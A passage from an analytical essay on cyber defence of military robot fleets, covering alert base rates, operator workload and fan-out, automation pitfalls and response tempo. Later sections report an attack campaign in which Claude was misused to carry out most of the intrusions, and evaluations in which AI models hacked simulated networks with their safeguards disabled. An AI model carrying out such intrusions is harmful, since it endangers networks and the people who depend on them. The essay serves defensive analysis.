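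The case is a good example of a flaw that a whole fleet shares. It also shows the limits of the argument that there are too few defenders. According to the newspaper's sources, the US government had known about the open link since the Bosnian war of the 1990s and had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. More cyber defenders, or a software agent on each aircraft, would not have helped much, because the aircraft needed encryption.

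In July 2025, The Record reported an attack on the distributors of "1001", a Russian version of the firmware (built-in software) for consumer drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The Russian army uses it to adapt these drones for combat. The intruders broke into the servers that distribute the firmware and put false messages on the terminals that load it onto drones. The terminals stopped working, and for a time Russian units lost a convenient way to prepare new drones. The developers disclosed the attack themselves, which makes it fairly credible that something happened. They also said that nobody had tampered with the firmware, but they had an obvious reason to reassure their users. If the intruders had altered it, they could have reached a large share of the fleet through one supplier.

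In April 2025, Forbes reported that Ukrainian drones carried malware to sabotage anyone who captured and reused them. The evidence for this is thinner, because the report relied on a video from Russian social media. Some of the malware reportedly damaged the USB port or blocked new firmware, and some could reveal the new operator's position. The claim is technically plausible, and Russia has good reason to look for such traps, but there is no public count of the drones or operators it lost to them.

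None of these cases involved malware spreading from robot to robot through a fleet, the kind of attack that would best support Kott's argument. Russia's attempt to get into Ukraine's combat data system through captured tablets comes closer, because the attackers planned to spread malware from one device to another. Armies hide successful attacks, so the public record probably understates the problem. Still, two of these weaknesses were in an unencrypted link and a distribution server, where a few people could have done a lot to improve security.

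### What happens when both sides invest more

If both attackers and defenders get more software agents to search for flaws, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examined this with a model of "zero days", which are flaws unknown to the software's makers and users. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender enough to find *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, and their expected number is

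E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The number of usable flaws an attacker can expect is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, where both sides always make equal efforts, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, because they will probably find different ones. The number peaks at 2.5 when each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, because growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

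The same pattern appears in their model of a ground invasion. A small army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate, while a large enough one can cover the whole front. More generally, they show that four conditions together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. With enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Some lower level of investment must leave gaps that an attacker can exploit. And the attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails everywhere.

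Where real software lies on this curve is uncertain. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite research suggesting that attackers and defenders seldom find the same flaws, which would put most systems on the early part, where more searching helps the attacker. Automation could change this because it increases the number of flaws each side finds. It may also lead both sides to find the same flaws if they use similar tools, which favours the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect ambiguous. Software has become much better at finding flaws since 2019, but that moves both sides along the curve and doesn't determine which side is ahead.

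Their basic model holds the number of flaws, *N*, fixed, but an army that buys robots quickly keeps adding new software. Buying more robots of the same type leaves *N* unchanged, though it makes each flaw more valuable to the attacker. Buying more types increases *N*. If the number of flaws doubles from 10 to 20 and both sides double their efforts from five to ten, the number of flaws the attacker can expect to exploit also doubles, from 2.5 to 5. Greater effort by both sides comes to favour the defender only if it grows faster than the number of flaws. An army with few cyber defenders therefore has a reason to buy fewer types of robot and test them thoroughly, even at the risk that one missed flaw exposes every robot.

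Garfinkel and Dafoe also apply their conditions to physical attacks by drone swarms. Defending drones might eventually fill the airspace around a target, since each can hover and fight several attackers in turn, and growth in drone numbers would then favour the defender. They call this plausible but far from certain. If they are right, armies have a strong incentive to buy still more drones, which their cyber defenders will have to protect.

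The cyber model also assumes that a defender who finds a flaw removes it everywhere. That is reasonable for a server in a data centre, but a jammed robot may not receive the patch for days. Suppose the defenders have found all ten flaws, but a fifth of the robots haven't yet received the patches. The attacker can still use every flaw it has found, but only against those robots. Better tools for finding flaws won't solve this by themselves, because the patches still have to reach the robots.

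## Cognitive load on soldiers and cyber defenders

Cognitive load is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment. A soldier who listens to a radio, reads a map and watches a street at the same time has a high load, even if each task is easy on its own.

Kott's last premise is about this soldier, whose other tasks leave no attention for cyber defence. Professional cyber defenders work on cyber defence full time, but their tools raise more alerts than they can investigate. Fewer and better alerts might be enough for them, whereas the soldier needs somebody or something else to do the work.

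### How researchers measure cognitive load

The most common measure of cognitive load is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their effort, frustration and performance, often on a 20-point scale. Researchers combine the six ratings into a score out of 100. Dykstra and Paul note in *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* that no score marks when the load becomes too high. The index is therefore mainly useful for comparing tasks. It also can't warn anyone during a task, because people fill it in afterwards.

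Another method is to give people a secondary task and measure how much of it they complete. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich imagine a person who guides a robot through a forest while counting birds. If a new control panel lets the person count more birds without slowing the robot, the robot must be taking up less attention. Real experiments tend to use mental arithmetic, and in one they cite, people did far more of it when the robot they were driving had more autonomy. This method is the closest to Kott's question, since looking after a robot's cybersecurity would be a secondary task for a soldier.

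Researchers can also record physiological signs, such as heart rate, brain activity and pupil size. These can be measured throughout a task, but stress and exertion can change some of them too.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can supervise without their performance falling. Olsen and Goodrich estimate it for robots from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it, and interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again.

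fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its operator can attend to ten other robots in the meantime. The fan-out is therefore 10/1 + 1 = 11.

A person operating eleven such robots has no attention left for cyber defence. If each robot also needed a minute of security checks each time the person attended to it, the interaction time would double and the fan-out would fall to six. A soldier who has another job and can give robots only a tenth of their attention could look after just one.

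Even eleven is optimistic, because two robots may need help at once and one of them then has to wait. Olsen and Goodrich add that robots get in each other's way when there are too many for the task. People also have to remember what each robot was doing, so the interaction time grows with the number of robots. Distrust also lowers fan-out. Someone who checks on a robot every four minutes, though it could work alone for ten, has a fan-out of five. A longer neglect time is not always better, since a slower robot takes longer to run into an obstacle but also gets less done.

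Interaction time is hard to observe because people spend most of it thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measure how long robots stay active and how many a person keeps running, then use the equation to calculate interaction effort.

No single fan-out holds for all tasks, and the load can depend on what happened a moment earlier. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly between clips, people tended to report a higher load than when it had stayed at the lower number. When the number rose by eight or more, they named the colour correctly less often. Battlefield swarms change size constantly as robots crash or arrive,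 so a fan-out measured with a steady number may be too high. But the participants came from an online panel and weren't trained operators, and in a real swarm, software could often report a missing drone.

### A field test with about a hundred robots

The best evidence that one person can run a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that a single human can.

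In November 2021, two commanders mostly took turns leading a swarm of ground robots and small drones in search of a high-value target in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The commander viewed a model of the town through a virtual-reality headset and gave orders, such as to survey a building. Software could then choose suitable robots, and each robot planned its own route. Much of a mission followed a plan the team had prepared.

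An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. It counted 60 or more as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%) reached that level. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of estimates below 60. The average estimate was about 47, and the longest spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

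The number of robots doesn't seem to have been the main cause of overload. The longest spell of overload came while the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to get 30 simulated robots to respond. On a day with important visitors, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes indicated overload, because the commander was hurrying to keep as many robots as possible moving and to free those that had blocked each other. After the visitors left, the figure fell to 5%, even though the team had added 30 simulated robots.

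Both commanders said that choosing robots by hand increased their workload. One felt "red lined" when they had to keep issuing such orders because they couldn't trust the software to choose. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about a network delay that left the robots' displayed positions at least half a minute out of date. In the fan-out formula, such failures shorten the neglect time and lengthen the interaction time. An earlier survey, *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), similarly reports that manual control produced the highest workload, but that studies disagreed on whether larger swarms increased it.

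"One person, 100 robots" overstates the result. Both commanders had been on the project since 2017 and had helped to develop the system. Other people changed the batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed on orders. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated, but not necessarily all at once. The robots recognised enemies by printed tags similar to barcodes, which is far easier than recognising real enemies. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work into five roles, including a commander who set the objectives, an operator who controlled the swarm directly and an engineer who looked after the robots' health.

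The workload figures are also uncertain. The headset couldn't track the commander's eyes, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual load with a constant from a model of a different task, supervising one drone. A constant misses any peaks in visual load, which one commander considered the most important part of the workload. Stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical load. At one point the algorithm put a commander's physical load in the overload range, though they were hardly moving. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3.1%.

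The commanders' tasks did not include defending the swarm against intruders. An average load of 47 suggests that they would often have had some attention to spare. But to a commander, a cyberattack would probably look much like the network failures did, with unresponsive robots, outdated positions and colleagues asking what is going on. It would demand the most attention when the commander had little to spare. This supports a narrower version of Kott's premise, which requires soldiers to be overloaded only during an attack, not all day. Kott's separate point about skills is unaffected, since even a commander with free time can't analyse malware without training.

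### Why most alerts are false

For cyber defenders, the overload is largely a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a network produces a million events a day, such as logins and file changes, and that ten of them are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false positive for only 0.1% of harmless ones. If *N* is the number of events, *m* the number that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

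alerts = *d* × *m* + *f* × (*N* − *m*)

Each day, the detector raises 9.9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 1% of the alerts are real. Investigating all 1,010 at ten minutes each takes 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. That would occupy more than half of a 39-member Cyber Protection Team, even if nobody took a day off.

The table compares this case with a network that has ten times as many devices and with a better detector.

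| | Starting case | Ten times the devices and attacks | Ten times the devices, same attacks | Starting case, false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 1,010 | 10,099 | 10,010 | 110 |
| Share that are real | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| Eight-hour shifts a day | 21 | 210 | 209 | 2.3 |

The common mistake of expecting most alerts from a "99% accurate" detector to be real is called the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores the base rate, the share of all events that are malicious. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because malicious events are rare, the false-positive rate is what limits a detector's performance. In the example, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch one more malicious event every ten days. To make half of the alerts real, the false-positive rate would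 have to fall to 0.001%, a hundredth of its starting value.

A detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a defender's workload. Roman (2025) reports in *Forging the Future* that a prototype of the US Army's monitoring system PANOPTIC JUNCTION detected 87% of malicious activity, but does not give a false-positive rate. On the example network, such a system would raise about 19 alerts a day at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and about 10,000 at 1%.

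The example exaggerates the work because it counts every alert separately. A faulty program may raise hundreds of identical alerts, which a defender can close all at once. A real intrusion often raises several alerts, which make it easier to spot. This is another reason a large fleet of one model need not mean much more work.

Software agents face the same base rates. If only 1% of alerts are real, acting on every alert is worthwhile only if the loss prevented in a real case is at least about a hundred times the harm of a needless action. An agent would therefore normally have to investigate first, as a person does.

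### Stress and attention in working defenders

Dykstra and Paul surveyed 126 operators at four sites of the US National Security Agency (NSA), who filled in 361 questionnaires before and after operations that lasted about five hours on average. According to their slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, average fatigue rose from 6.19 to 9.47 on a 20-point scale, an increase of 53%, and average frustration rose from 6.57 to 9.02, an increase of 37%. The changes look smaller when expressed as shares of the whole scale, at 16% for fatigue and 12% for frustration. Longer operations were more tiring, and Paul and Dykstra advise managers to review their rules on breaks and operation length.

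The operators' average TLX score was 44.55 out of 100, which is probably too high. It equals the plain average of the six ratings on the slides, including 14.2 out of 20 for performance. A high performance rating in this survey seems to mean that the operator succeeded, since higher ratings went with lower frustration, so the calculation counts success as part of the load. Reversing that rating would lower the score to about 38.

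The survey is also weak evidence about alert overload. The operators were doing what Dykstra and Paul call tactical cyber operations, which aim for a specific effect on a network and depend on speed and precision. Dykstra and Paul contrast these with routine alert monitoring, which they say usually involves little time pressure outside emergencies. The operators also generally felt they had succeeded, so although the study shows that the work is tiring, it doesn't show that tired operators miss intrusions.

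People who watch alerts can be expected to miss some for two reasons. One is declining vigilance, in which people looking for rare signals tend to notice fewer of them over time. Sawyer and colleagues ran a 40-minute simulation of cyber monitoring. According to Dykstra and Paul's summary, the results were consistent with those from air traffic control and medical monitoring, and mental workload was high. The other reason is alert fatigue, in which people take alerts less seriously after seeing many false ones. In the example above, a defender who investigates 48 alerts in a shift encounters a real one about every two shifts, with roughly a hundred false ones in between.

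The NSA has written that the growing volume of alerts puts greater demands on operators. Staff twice dismissed a Department of Homeland Security breach as a false positive. Alert fatigue would produce this kind of mistake, but there is no public evidence that it caused this one.

### What AI assistants have done for analysts so far

The US Army is trying to reduce this burden with AI assistants. It says the assistants on its Gabriel Nimbus platform let soldiers concentrate on assessing threats that the software has already identified. Roman reports that tools from another Army project, GEMINI, helped uncover an enemy's hidden control channels in internet traffic within minutes, where older methods would have taken days.

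Both accounts come from the command that uses the tools, and neither compares analysts who have an assistant with analysts who don't. A convincing trial would give both groups the same intrusions, mixed with a realistic number of false alerts, and measure how many intrusions each group missed as well as how much time the assistant saved.

Growth in the number of devices and attacks could outweigh even a large gain in speed. If an assistant cut the time for each alert from ten minutes to two, the work in the example would fall from 21 shifts a day to about four. With ten times the devices and attacks, it would rise to 42, twice the original number. To keep up with such growth, the software would have to close most alerts without a person seeing them.

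### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper on industrial control rooms by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes problems that tend to arise when people supervise automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people with the ones they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest. People must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, but they are bad at watching a system that rarely fails. And because they seldom do the work themselves, they lose the skill they would need to take over.

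De Lucia and colleagues suggest that an agent could refer a case to a human analyst when it has low or moderate confidence in a detection. This rule is sensible, but analysts would no longer see the easy cases that used to teach beginners what an intrusion looks like.

Harder cases may not be more tiring for analysts. Dykstra and Paul cite a study by Greenlee and colleagues that compared triage, where analysts sort new alerts, with escalation, where they examine the suspicious ones more closely. Dykstra and Paul write that workload increased from triage to escalation, but the TLX workload scores they give fell from 51.94 to 40.04. If the scores are right, sorting large numbers of alerts is the more burdensome task, and automating it would help.

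How much practice analysts lose depends on how many the army keeps on duty. Suppose an agent handles nine of the ten malicious events each day, as well as nine-tenths of the false alerts. If the army keeps 21 analysts on duty, each will see a real intrusion once in 21 shifts, instead of once in two. If it keeps only two, each will see real intrusions as often as before, though only difficult ones, and the army will have few people to call on if the agent fails. Exercises with recorded or staged intrusions could make up for some of the lost practice, but they would take up some of the time the agent saves.

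Over-reliance is a related problem, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it properly. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. Those participants did worse than people without the aid, because they missed events it failed to point out and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Cyber defenders face a similar temptation. If an agent is right about 999 alerts in 1,000, a reviewer who approves everything will almost never be wrong and will save a lot of time.

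This also makes a fall in cognitive load hard to interpret, because a defender who has stopped checking the agent will report a lower TLX score, and so will one whom the agent has helped. Researchers therefore need to plant some mistakes by the agent in their trials and count how many are caught.

### When delegation reduces the load

Delegation authorizes a machine to take a class of actions without approval for each one. It reduces a person's load only if supervising the machine takes less effort than doing the work. Suppose a defender needs ten minutes to investigate an alert. An agent takes over but gets 2% of alerts wrong, and each mistake takes two hours to fix, which adds an average of 2.4 minutes per alert. If the defender also spends six minutes checking each decision, the total is 8.4 minutes, and delegation saves only 1.6 minutes per alert. If the defender checks only one decision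 in ten, the total is 3 minutes.

Checking an agent's decisions less saves time only if the mistakes that slip through are minor. If an agent needlessly quarantines a file, the mistake is a nuisance that somebody will soon complain about. But a real intrusion that the agent dismisses may go unnoticed for months and take far more than two hours to deal with. Defenders therefore gain most by delegating decisions whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse.

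How long a check takes depends partly on whether people can follow the agent's reasoning. Dotterrer and colleagues argue that operators must be able to understand why an agent acted and judge whether to intervene. If an agent gives no reasons, a defender has to repeat the investigation to check it, so the six minutes in the example become ten and delegation adds to the work. A readable explanation shortens the check, but a convincing but wrong one could encourage over-reliance.

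The OFFSET commanders said that questions from colleagues added to their workload, because they had to leave the virtual town, work out what the colleague wanted and then find their place again. An agent that asked for permission ten times an hour would add to a cyber defender's workload in the same way, even if each answer took only a few seconds.

Supervision makes even less sense for the soldier in Kott's premise. If an agent on a supply robot asks a platoon leader whether to quarantine a file, the leader has to stop what they are doing to answer a question they probably don't understand. De Lucia and colleagues would show soldiers only the small share of the agents' alerts that matters for their mission. A platoon leader needs to know that a robot's position may be wrong, but a decision about the file should go to a cyber defender if the link works, and otherwise to the agent.

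## Tempo and the time left for a human decision

A cyber defender with few alerts and attention to spare can still be too slow. Kott's premise about tempo concerns a battle between robots, but a person's chance of stopping an intrusion depends more narrowly on how long the intruder needs compared with how long the defenders take to notice, decide and act.

### Speed and tempo

Speed is how quickly a person or machine completes one task. Tempo is the rate at which a side completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting, relative to its opponent. An EDR tool that recognises malware within a second is fast, but the defence as a whole has a slow tempo if a duty officer then takes 45 minutes to approve a response.

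The idea of tempo owes much to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a repeated cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. When malware infects a laptop in a brigade headquarters, the cyber defender observes an alert, orients by working out what the intruder has reached and what the brigade needs the laptop for, decides whether to disconnect it, and acts by sending the command. The intruder goes through the same steps, looking for other computers within reach, working out which are worth having, choosing one and trying to get in.

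Boyd argued that the side with the faster cycle tends to win, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. If an intruder reaches a new computer every 20 minutes and the defender needs an hour for each cycle, the intruder will be on three other computers by the time the defender disconnects the first. An hour later, the defender has dealt with those three, but the intruder has reached three more.

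This reasoning assumes that each side's moves are about equally large. A defender who cuts the headquarters off from every other network stops many of the intruder's moves at once, so a slow defender can still win with a drastic action, though the brigade loses communications. It also assumes that the faster side understands what is going on, since a defender gains nothing by disconnecting the laptop within seconds when a clerk has only forgotten a password.

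Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, distinguished "human speed, machine speed and organizational speed" after an exercise in April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Eubank did not define the terms there, but their meaning is fairly clear. Human speed is how fast a person can read and consider an alert, usually minutes. Machine speed is how fast software can process the same alert, often seconds or less. Organisational speed is how long it takes to find the computer's owner, get permission, change a rule or buy a tool, which can take minutes to years. An army can buy faster software and gain almost no tempo if its organisation stays as slow as before.

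### Throughput and latency

Defenders can fall behind because they have too much work or because each response takes too long. Throughput is the amount of work a system completes in a given time, and latency is the delay before a particular piece of work is complete.

Fourteen defenders who each clear six alerts an hour can clear 84 an hour between them. If 100 alerts arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 16 an hour and reaches 128 after an eight-hour shift. If the defenders take alerts in order, a new one then waits about an hour and a half before anyone looks at it. The team's limited capacity causes this delay, even though each defender still clears an alert in ten minutes.

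More defenders can fix this. Seventeen could clear 102 alerts an hour, just enough to stop the backlog from growing without limit. Alerts would still have to wait, because they come in bursts and some take far longer than ten minutes to investigate. Assuming random arrivals and widely varying investigation times, the standard formula for such queues gives an average wait of 27 minutes with 17 defenders and about one minute with 20. Fewer false positives or quicker investigations would also shorten the wait. An army could therefore keep people in charge of closing alerts, though it might still prefer to let software close them by itself because that is cheaper than hiring.

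Latency is different. The defenders stop the intruder in time only if

detection time + investigation time + approval time + action time < time the intruder needs

If approval alone takes 45 minutes and the intruder needs only 30, extra analysts don't help, because they all wait for the same officer's permission. Somebody has to remove or shorten a step. Of the two problems, only this one can make delegation to a machine necessary, and only if no arrangement among people is quick enough. A commander could first give the analyst on duty the authority to disconnect computers.

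### How quickly intruders move

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time taken to move from the first compromised computer to a second. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its *Global Threat Report* that criminal intruders averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells EDR software, so it benefits when customers believe they need quicker tools, but it also monitors so many networks that its figures are hard to replace. The figures describe criminals, who want money soon, and may be a poor guide to military intruders.

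The 29-minute average lets us estimate how much each saved minute improves the chance of stopping an intruder before they leave the first computer. The table below assumes that detection takes two minutes, a human investigation ten, and disconnecting the computer one. It also assumes that an intruder still on the first computer has the same chance of breaking out each minute, so the share still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/29).

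| Who authorises the response | Minutes from entry to containment | Intruders contained before breakout |
|---|---|---|
| A duty officer who takes 45 minutes | 58 | 14% |
| A duty officer who takes 5 minutes | 18 | 54% |
| The analyst on duty | 13 | 64% |
| A cyber defence agent that investigates within seconds | 3 | 90% |

In this example, letting the analyst decide helps more (50 percentage points) than then replacing the analyst with an agent (another 26). Those 26 points could still matter a great deal, depending on how much harm an intruder does after breaking out and how often the agent disconnects a healthy computer. Even the agent is too late for an intruder who breaks out in 27 seconds, because detection takes two minutes. Late containment still helps, because cleaning two computers after an hour is much easier than cleaning two hundred after a week.

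Criminal groups often divide the work, so that one group breaks in and hands its access to another, which might then encrypt the victim's data for ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, from Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins for paying customers, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs what the second group needs during the break-in itself. Defenders can also save time by preparing their actions in advance.

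The time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation has shrunk so far that one estimate is negative. Mandiant puts the mean for 2025 at −7 days, so on average attackers exploited a flaw a week before its patch came out. A few flaws that attackers had known about for months could lower this mean considerably, so most flaws may not fit the pattern. CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026) instead measures from the release of a proof of concept, a public demonstration that a flaw is exploitable. From January to June 2026, 88% of the exploitation CrowdStrike observed of flaws with a proof of concept came within 48 hours of its release.

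Some of the quickest attackers had links to governments. CrowdStrike found activity by a group linked to Belarus just over 20 hours after a Linux flaw was disclosed, and two groups linked to China attacked within 24 hours of another disclosure. The first day's numbers can be misleading, because about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours of the Linux case had to do with testing the published code.

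CrowdStrike notes that exploitation was speeding up before the most capable AI models appeared. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that earlier editions of the company's *Threat Hunting Report* counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, whereas the 2026 edition includes automated attacks. Automated attacks are presumably faster, so this change could account for part of any apparent acceleration between editions.

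Eubank told reporters that telling somebody to "patch faster" was "just unrealistic" now that AI tools can find and attack flaws so quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Patching faster is impossible when attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. Defenders can still reduce the number of computers attackers can reach, but some attackers will get in, and defenders then have to detect and contain them.

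Detection is much slower than the other steps. Dwell time is the number of days between an intruder's entry and its discovery. Mandiant's median for 2025, from investigations that took over 500,000 hours, was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. However, defenders found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Mandiant has a commercial interest in these figures, and its sample contains only organisations that had an incident serious enough to investigate.

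When detection takes fourteen days, or about 20,000 minutes, cutting 45 minutes of approval makes little difference. The table's most generous assumption is therefore that detection takes two minutes. The argument for delegation applies to intrusions that defenders detect quickly but handle too slowly. If intruders go unnoticed for months, improving detection should come before speeding up decisions.

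### What AI has changed

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude to carry out most of the attack. Dotterrer and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack. Claude directed freely available security-testing tools with little human involvement and, despite mistakes in its reasoning, compromised several networks at the same time. Dotterrer and colleagues conclude that defenders must now respond to attacks that advance as fast as a language model can produce text.

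The campaign is relevant to how many incidents defenders must handle at once, as well as how quickly they must respond. Software that attacks many networks at once creates simultaneous incidents that a human team, breaking into the same networks one after another, would have spread out over time. Even if each intrusion were no faster than before, an organisation defending all of those networks would need more people, or more help from machines, on the same day.

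One campaign is not enough to show a trend, and Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". The vast majority of successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and organisational failures. The evidence for a trend is stronger in 2026.

In August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA issued joint advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. These PLCs are small industrial computers that control pumps and machinery in factories, water plants and parts of the defence industry. Attackers, whom the agencies did not identify, were using AI to write programs to break into poorly protected devices. The agencies wrote that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time this takes, but gave no measurements.

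In this case, AI shortened the preparation. An attacker who needs two days instead of two months to write a program can attack sooner and try more targets, but the defender doesn't necessarily have less time to respond to an alert. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, said that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time", as Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*.

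By the autumn, attackers were also using AI to speed up the intrusions themselves. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from 1 December, reports "numerous" incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate stages of attacks on federal, state and local agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Four days after the alert, the FBI warned that such campaigns had been taking place around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

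According to CISA, the agents use the same techniques against the same flaws as human attackers, but faster and against more targets. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) cites a report by Italy's cybersecurity agency that agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours, working in parallel without human help. A defender with a one-hour cycle would have had a few chances to respond, but would have had to do so in many places at once.

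### A fast attacker without an opponent

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured what AI models can do on their own in simulated networks. The hardest of these networks, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with fairly strong security and has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Security specialists had reviewed the design, so the models had to find a route that its builders had missed.

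EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated infrastructure failure ending the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' use for hacking, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

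The simulated network had no security team. AISI had acknowledged the same limitation in its earlier tests, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The models on Zero Energy could therefore set off alerts without consequence. In 5 hours and 18 minutes, a defender with a 58-minute response could have completed five full response cycles, if the attack had raised an alert early on. A model that had to avoid alerts might have needed longer, failed, or found a quieter route just as quickly. Tempo is relative to an opponent, so a test without one can show that a model is capable and fast, but not that it would outpace a human defence.

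Machines are already much faster than humans on individual tasks. Digital Today reports that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, took 10 minutes and 22 seconds in an AISI test to work out how a program functioned, which might take a human expert about 12 hours. That is roughly 70 times faster. But this is one task, and an intrusion also involves waiting for slow networks, for scans to finish, or for a user to log in, which a faster model can do little to shorten.

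AISI also estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of 8 months, and newer models have since exceeded the trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The estimate concerns how much of an attack a model can handle without help. It doesn't measure speed directly, but a model that needs no help doesn't have to wait for its operator.

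### Intrusions that take months

Many of the intrusions that worry armed forces most are slow. AA26-231A assesses that the attackers were probably carrying out persistent reconnaissance to prepare for later disruption. Spies, too, usually want to stay in a network for as long as possible.

Long preparation gives defenders time only if they notice it. If an intruder spends 120 days preparing and then needs one minute to wipe a set of computers, defenders who find the intruder on day 30 have 90 days left, enough for three of the 28-day missions that Wleklinski and colleagues calculated as the best case for a Cyber Protection Team. If the first alert comes when the wiping starts, less than a minute is left and nobody can approve a response in time. Whether the intrusion calls for human investigators or an autonomous agent therefore depends on when defenders detect it.

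The KA-SAT attack was similar to the second case, although it unfolded more slowly. Viasat's staff had more than an hour between the first malicious traffic and the mass loss of modems, but they spent it on individual modems while the attacker worked from the management network. In Boyd's terms, they were poorly oriented. Quicker approval would probably not have helped, because nobody yet knew which action to approve.

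A defensive agent's access to data can matter more than its speed, because even an agent that reacts within a millisecond is no use on a device from which it gets no data. Kutscher describes intruders who establish themselves on routers and VPN appliances, which usually can't run EDR software. One type of malware stayed on such devices for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so investigators could no longer tell how the intruder had got in.

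Speed can even be a disadvantage for an attacker. CISA advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity, which are typical of the new AI-run intrusions. A military intruder who wants to read an enemy's plans for a year has good reason to move slowly and look like an ordinary administrator. At the start of an offensive, the same intruder may hurry instead, because discovery no longer matters and the aim is to disable as much as possible before anyone can react.

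The premise about tempo is therefore strongest for attacks that destroy or disable something immediately, such as malware that wipes a robot's navigation software during an assault. It is weak for espionage, which may well be most of what military cyber defenders deal with in peacetime. It is hard to say how often destructive attacks occur on military networks, because the published figures on breakout and dwell times come mostly from companies.

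### When the organisation is the slow step

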